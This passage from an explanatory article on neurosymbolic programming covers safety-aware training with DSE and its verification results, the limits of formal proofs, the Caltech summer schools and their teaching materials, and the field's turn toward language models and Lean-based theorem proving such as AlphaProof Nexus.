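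Checking every path soon becomes impractical. The thermostat program has up to 2¹⁹ paths, because the first of its 20 steps has a fixed branch and each of the other 19 can take either of two. Slides by Yang and Chaudhuri give a maximum of 4¹⁵ paths, or about a billion, for another test program that steers an aircraft.

Branches also make training harder. In any single run, a small change in the network's weights usually doesn't change which branch the program takes, so the gradient contains no information about the other branch. The gradient is undefined at the threshold, where the outcome jumps. Training can also eliminate whole paths. If it pushed isOn entirely above 0.5, only the heating path would remain, and the gradient would not guide the weights back towards cooling.

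### Putting safety into the training

DSE chooses branches at random, with probabilities that depend smoothly on the weights. In the example, three quarters of the isOn range is at or below 0.5, so DSE samples the cooling path with probability 0.75 and the heating path with probability 0.25. Sampling also avoids following every path. In the experiments, DSE sampled 50 paths for each starting range.

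Each sampled path τ has a safety loss U(τ), which is a smooth substitute for the worst case on that path. The loss is the sum of penalties for the sets of states along the path. A set's penalty is 0 if it lies wholly within the safe range, the fraction outside if it is partly outside, and 1 plus its distance to the safe range if it is wholly outside. The heating path covers 16 degrees, 3 of them too hot, so its loss is 3/16, or about 0.19. The average loss over both paths, weighted by probability, is about 0.047.

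The gradient of this average has two parts:

```
∇ E[U(τ)]  =  E[ ∇U(τ) ]  +  E[ U(τ) · ∇ log p(τ) ]
```

E is the average over sampled paths, p(τ) is the probability of a path, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights. The first part makes each path safer. For example, lowering the maximum heating from 22 to 19 degrees would cut the heating path's loss to zero. The second part makes unsafe paths less likely. Shifting isOn down to between 0.15 and 0.55 would halve the probability of heating, and therefore the average loss. The second part alone is REINFORCE, a standard estimator from 1992, which assumes that a path's loss doesn't depend on the weights. Here the loss does depend on them, so Yang and Chaudhuri derived the version with both parts.

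Training minimises Q + λC, where Q measures how poorly the networks imitate recorded examples of good behaviour, C is the average safety loss, and λ sets the weight given to safety.

### What the experiments found

Yang and Chaudhuri compared DSE with two alternatives. One trained on the examples alone, without accounting for safety. The other, DiffAI+, was their extension of a leading method for training verifiable networks. After a branch, DiffAI+ merges the results from the two paths into one range that covers both. In the thermostat example, that range would be 58 to 86 degrees, which includes temperatures between 62 and 70 that neither path can produce.

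After training, a separate verifier divided the starting conditions into at least 10,000 small boxes and tried to prove that every path from every box was safe. The table gives the share of paths proved safe for the smallest and largest training sets.

| Task | Training examples | DSE | DiffAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 200 | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| Thermostat | 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Aircraft avoiding a collision | 150 | 0.99 | 0.22 |
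| Aircraft avoiding a collision | 7,500 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Two cars on a racetrack | 200 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Two cars on a racetrack | 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

The racetrack task gives the strongest evidence for the method. The recorded examples came from a path planner that avoided walls but ignored the other car, so more examples couldn't teach the networks to keep the cars apart. Only the safety loss contained that information. Training for safety had little effect on accuracy in these three tasks. On the fourth, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the programs trained with DSE imitated the examples less accurately as they became safer.

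Yang and Chaudhuri designed five additional small programs to bring out the difference between the methods, so the comparison favours DSE in that respect. DSE scored at least 0.70 on all five, and DiffAI+ scored zero on most. The networks in these five programs had up to two million parameters, but those in the thermostat, aircraft and racetrack programs had fewer than 9,000 each. Even so, the racetrack program took about 13 hours to train.

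A score of 0.99 also doesn't prove that the program is safe, because about one path in a hundred remains unproved. Some of those paths may be safe, since simple ranges overstate what can happen. The separate check is necessary because the training loss relies on sampling, which may miss a rare unsafe path. More precise ranges would help the verifier but could hurt training. If each starting range is so narrow that it leads down only one path, the gradient has no probabilities to adjust.

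### What a proof leaves out

Even a score of exactly 1 would apply only to the conditions the developers specified. For the thermostat, those are 20 steps, a starting temperature between 60 and 64 degrees, and a room that warms and cools according to the program's own equations. The proof doesn't cover a room that starts at 59 degrees or has an open window.

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) divides such a proof into three steps, using the example of one car following another. The first establishes a property of the network itself, which works with numbers scaled to between −1 and 1. The second translates this into a property of real distances and speeds. The third shows, from the equations of motion, that the cars never collide, provided the front car keeps a constant speed. Different tools suit different steps, and errors can arise between steps. Komendantskaya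 also cites cases in which programming bugs and rounding errors in network verifiers undermined their results. One response is for the verifier to produce a certificate that a much simpler program can check, and researchers have proved one such checker correct.

It is harder to ensure that the symbols mean what they should. Marra and colleagues discuss a driving system that has to stop for red lights and pedestrians. Since both require the same action, the network may learn to label pedestrians as red lights, and the system will still pass every test of whether it stops. A proof that it always stops when the network labels something a red light would also hold. But if engineers reuse the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights, the ambulance could fail to stop for a pedestrian.

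## What grew out of the school?

The clearest product of the 2022 school is its teaching material. Chaudhuri and his co-teachers presented shortened versions of the tutorial at two major conferences within seven months, and a second school took place in 2024. The school's effect on research is harder to establish, because the Expeditions project was already paying many of the same people to work together and because large language models were changing the field at the same time.

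### The tutorial after Pasadena

At NeurIPS in December 2022, Chaudhuri and colleagues added a panel on how researchers in machine learning and programming languages could work together. Chaudhuri, Sehgal and Solar-Lezama then taught the material in two 90-minute sessions on 16 January 2023 at POPL, a leading conference on programming languages. They aimed to teach participants to modify a DSL, set up a learning problem in it, and train and analyse a model. Both the NeurIPS and POPL versions were shortened from the school's tutorial in Pasadena.

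It is less certain that the rest of Chaudhuri's teaching grew out of the school, since he had a new survey to present and would probably have given talks anyway. In February 2023 he spoke at INSAIT, an AI institute in Bulgaria. He also gave an introductory talk at the University of Pennsylvania, titled "Neurosymbolic Programming for Science" (*ASSET Seminar*, undated). Both talks drew on behavioural neuroscience, as the school's exercises had. In April 2024 he and Sehgal taught a session for software engineers in Lisbon. ICSE's *Tutorial on Neuro-symbolic Programming* (2024) describes it as hands-on practice in writing programs with both neural networks and if-then-else statements.

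Omar Costilla-Reyes, who had answered enquiries about the school, and Jose Cambronero of Microsoft organised a two-day workshop at MIT on AI for code and science. MIT's event listing has no year, but its first abstract opens with nearly the same sentences as the 2022 paper by Sun and colleagues, so the workshop probably came after the school.

One of its four sessions covered designing molecules. Chemists often have only a few dozen examples of the kind of molecule they want, while the usual neural methods need tens of thousands. Many of the molecules a network proposes also can't be made in a laboratory. The session's method learns a grammar, a set of rules for assembling a molecule piece by piece, then tunes it to reflect chemical knowledge. NEAR, by contrast, takes the grammar of its DSL as given. In another session, Miles Cranmer, then at Princeton, taught symbolic regression, the search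 for a short formula that fits a set of measurements. The other two covered repairing C programs that fail to compile and altering code to trigger activity in chosen regions of a reader's brain. Class Central's *AI for Code and Science* lists the Expeditions project as the last topic of the opening talk, which ties the workshop more closely to the grant than to the school.

### The second school

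In 2022 MIT CSAIL reported that the team had confirmed a second school for the following year, but no announcement, programme or recording of a 2023 edition is known. The next documented edition began on 10 June 2024, when Chaudhuri posted on X that he, Sehgal and Kavi Gupta of MIT had taught the first part of the neurosymbolic programming tutorial that morning. A session on a language called Scallop followed. The Scallop team's exercise files, Scallop (2024), are headed "Scallop Summer School (Salem, MA 2024)". The heading and the post make Salem, Massachusetts, the likely venue, though no official announcement is available to confirm it. No later edition is known.

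Scallop reverses the division of labour in NEAR. The user writes a program of logical rules, and training adjusts the neural network that supplies the rules with facts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network gives one handwritten digit a probability of 0.6 of being a 3 and 0.4 of being a 5, and a second digit a probability of 0.7 of being a 4 and 0.3 of being a 2. A rule that adds the digits then gives a total of 7 a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. If the correct total is 7, gradient descent can adjust the network to raise this probability without labels for the individual digits.

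The Scallop team had its own teaching programme. PLDI's *Scallop* (2023) lists one of the team's tutorials for June 2023 at another programming languages conference. Two team members also discussed their paper with the Expeditions project's reading group in April 2023, which may be how Scallop became part of the 2024 school.

Gupta and Sehgal ran the rest of the exercises with *The neurosym Library*, a Python package that combines tools for designing DSLs, searching for programs and extracting reusable code. The three notebooks covered classification, regression and library learning. The data were synthetic, unlike the mouse recordings used in 2022, and students now wrote part of the DSL themselves. For the regression exercise, they looked at a plotted curve, guessed which operations might have produced it, such as a sine or a power, added those operations to the DSL and let NEAR search for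 the best formula. With synthetic data, the result can be compared with the true formula, but you can't tell from it whether the method would help a biologist.

The library, neurosym, is the most tangible result of the second school, but it remains unfinished. Its developers warn on the PyPI download page for version 0.0.80, *Neurosymbolic Library*, against using it for research or production. Chaudhuri argued in his 2025 survey that the field needed an equivalent of PyTorch, the software most researchers use to build neural networks, but by its developers' account, neurosym is not ready for that role.

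### Testing the claim of a community

The organisers wanted the school to build momentum for the research. No attendance figures are available for 2022 or 2024, and no NSF outcome report for the project has been found, so the best remaining evidence of whether it did is who later worked together.

The paper by Sun and colleagues brought together people from MIT, Caltech and UT Austin within months of the school, and NSF's publication database credits it to the Expeditions grant. But Chaudhuri, Yue and Solar-Lezama had written papers together long before 2022, and the grant existed to produce this kind of work. In its award abstract, NSF expected the team to build its techniques into tools for scientists in a variety of fields. A paper on neurosymbolic programming for science and a software library were therefore likely even without the school.

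A better candidate is LaSR, a 2024 system for symbolic regression. Chaudhuri wrote the paper with Arya Grayeli, Sehgal, Costilla-Reyes and Cranmer. Cranmer was not one of the project's twelve listed members, but he had taught at Costilla-Reyes's workshop, and Costilla-Reyes and Sehgal had both worked on the 2022 school. The five may well have come together through these teaching events, but they may equally have met through Cranmer's research, since many scientists already used his symbolic regression software.

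Other signs of a community are informal. Chaudhuri and Yue were programme chairs of ICLR 2024, a large machine learning conference. Chaudhuri called a neurosymbolic meetup there "a big success" and credited Theo Olausson with organising it. Olausson had already written a paper on library learning with Kevin Ellis, who co-wrote the 2021 survey. All the recorded collaborators were established researchers or members of their groups. No comparable information is available about the students from other backgrounds whom the 2022 call had invited, such as Felipe del Río.

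### The larger school with a similar name

The similarly named Neuro-Symbolic AI Summer School is a separate series. According to its organisers (Neuro-Symbolic AI Summer School, 2023), it began as IBM events and held its first school in August 2022, a month after the one at Caltech. The non-profit Centaur AI Institute (2024) now runs it online for free and reported more than 3,500 registrants for 2023. The institute's event pages list 2,369 attendees for 2025 (Centaur AI Institute, 2025) and 2,590 for 2026 (Centaur AI Institute, 2026). Because the school is livestreamed, these attendance figures probably count sign-ups rather than viewers.

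The school's syllabus leans towards logic and is broader than that of the Caltech tutorial, which kept to the single problem of learning a program from data. According to *Schedule* (2023), the first day of that year's school started with two hours on knowledge representation and logical reasoning, then moved on to logic that handles probabilities. Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award winner, spoke about robust logic. The 2026 edition included robotics, planning, talks from companies and a panel called "Are LLMs Oversold?", but no session had program synthesis in its title.

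Interest in the wider subject also supports in-person schools. The *12th ScaDS.AI Summer School on Neuro+Symbolic AI* (2026) reports more than a hundred participants in Leipzig that June. None of these numbers is evidence of the Caltech school's influence, because the IBM series began independently within weeks of it.

### Language models take over the writing

The Expeditions project's researchers were moving away from the methods they had taught. Understanding the World Through Code's *Neurosymbolic Reading Group* lists 20 sessions between January and November 2023. The first, eight days after the POPL tutorial, covered NEAR, a method for searching a DSL. At least 11 of the others covered language models, and none covered another method of that kind.

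The second session covered Binder, which uses a language model to turn a question into a program in an ordinary language such as SQL, the standard language for databases. The program can call the language model again for steps that SQL can't express. For example, a program that counts the European products in a table that cost over €10 would use SQL to compare the prices and the model to judge which countries are European. Like the mouse rule with its `facing` module, this program is part code and part network. But nobody had to design a DSL or search for programs in it, and Binder needed only a few worked examples.

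Other sessions looked at ways to catch a language model's mistakes. In one method, a second network ranks candidate programs using the results of running them. The group also read *Reasoning or Reciting?*, which changes the rules of familiar tasks to test how far language models generalise and how far they repeat what they have seen.

Chaudhuri's own work moved in the same direction. In November 2021 he summed up a paper from his group with the words "Codex/GPT is not all you need". By 2025 he described language models as a powerful response to the two main weaknesses of neurosymbolic programming. One is the search over architectures, which a language model can often avoid by writing a whole program directly. The other is specification, because a scientist has to design a suitable DSL and state the right constraints, and a badly chosen restriction can exclude good programs. Language models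 had already translated informal mathematics into formal statements, and Chaudhuri suggested that they might do the same for specifications.

He made an exception for new kinds of program. He argued that language models are most useful when the answer follows patterns common in existing code, and that generating an entirely novel architecture "remains a hard open problem". LaSR was one attempt to deal with this. It keeps a pool of candidate formulas and improves them by evolution, while a language model guides the changes and builds a library of useful concepts. Chaudhuri reports that it found a new scaling law for language models, a formula that relates a model's performance to quantities such as its size. LaSR still searches, but it uses a general language model where NEAR trained small networks from scratch.

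### Proofs in place of classifiers

Chaudhuri has been on leave at Google DeepMind since the autumn of 2024, working on AI for mathematics. UT Austin's *Biography* lists him as a Senior Staff Research Scientist there. The move took him back towards formal methods, the subject of his doctorate, because much of the work uses proof assistants such as Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step.

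Copra, an earlier system from his Austin laboratory, shows the basic loop. It asks a language model for the next step of a proof, applies the step to simplify the problem, and asks again. According to UT Austin's *John Simon Guggenheim Foundation Names Computer Scientist 2025 Fellow* (2025), this works only if someone has already stated the theorem, and Chaudhuri planned to use his fellowship to design an agent that proposes problems as well. In July 2024 his group released PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems for such systems. The provers of the time could solve almost none of the problems.

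By May 2026, AI systems were proving open conjectures. George Tsoukalas, a doctoral student of Chaudhuri's who also works at DeepMind, is first author of the paper on AlphaProof Nexus, a system built on Google's Gemini models. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes how the system's agents edit marked sections of an unfinished Lean proof and pass some of the gaps to AlphaProof, an earlier specialised prover. Other agents rate the unfinished proofs, and the system continues working on the promising ones. AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and 44 of 492 conjectures from the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

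This broadly resembles NEAR, which also uses a neural network to estimate which partial programs are most promising to extend. But NEAR's symbolic part, a DSL, limits which programs the search can write, while Lean lets the model write any proof and then rejects the wrong ones.

The researchers also compared the full system with simpler versions, including a basic agent that had neither AlphaProof nor the evolutionary selection of proofs. All the versions had high success rates on the easier Erdős problems, but the full system kept an advantage on the hardest ones. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that the researchers credited the simpler versions' success to better language models and feedback from Lean's compiler, and saw a general shift from specially trained systems to "simple agentic loops". Chaudhuri wrote that the project had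 made the team revise "many priors", above all about what simple methods can do with current models.

Results from August 2026 support that reading. *OEIS Open* (2026) gave general language models the same 492 conjectures, with a limit of $50 for each. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of them, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%, compared with 9% for AlphaProof Nexus at a similar cost. On a sample of 100 conjectures with a limit of $200, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44%. Part of the gap probably reflects newer models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the simpler design, but it does show how quickly a general model can overtake a more elaborate system.

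### Is there still a case for searching a DSL?

One answer is that symbols are best left outside the learning system. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* defends the connectionist view that people learn formal symbol manipulation with effort rather than being born with it. On this view, programs and proof languages are external tools for both people and neural networks. The networks succeed because they are flexible enough to learn irregular patterns as well as regular ones, and a hand-designed DSL gives up some of that flexibility from the start. The recent results in mathematics fit this view well, since a general model writes the proof and uses Lean as a tool.

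Marra and colleagues agree that tools such as proof checkers are already central to leading AI systems, but they see further uses for built-in symbolic structure. One of their reasons is efficiency. People now use large language models for many tasks that simpler tools could handle, and the researchers hypothesize that explicit rules might allow a much smaller model to learn from less data. They add that neural sampling alone can struggle to meet several strict requirements at once, such as when designing a protein with a given charge and fixed amino acids at certain positions. However, exact symbolic reasoning can become intractable when it involves many uncertain symbols.

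Mathematics is also unusually well suited to generating freely and checking afterwards, because Lean can confirm that a proof is correct even if no human can follow it. No equivalent checker exists for a rule about when one mouse is sniffing another. A high score on labelled video doesn't show that the rule captures what the biologist means, so someone has to read the rule, and a small language of familiar terms makes that easier. But a language model could also write programs in such a DSL, which would keep them readable and make NEAR's search unnecessary. A useful experiment would be to give a current language model the school's mouse data and DSL, and compare its programs with NEAR's for accuracy, cost and how well biologists understand them. Neither Chaudhuri's survey nor Marra and colleagues' paper reports such a comparison.
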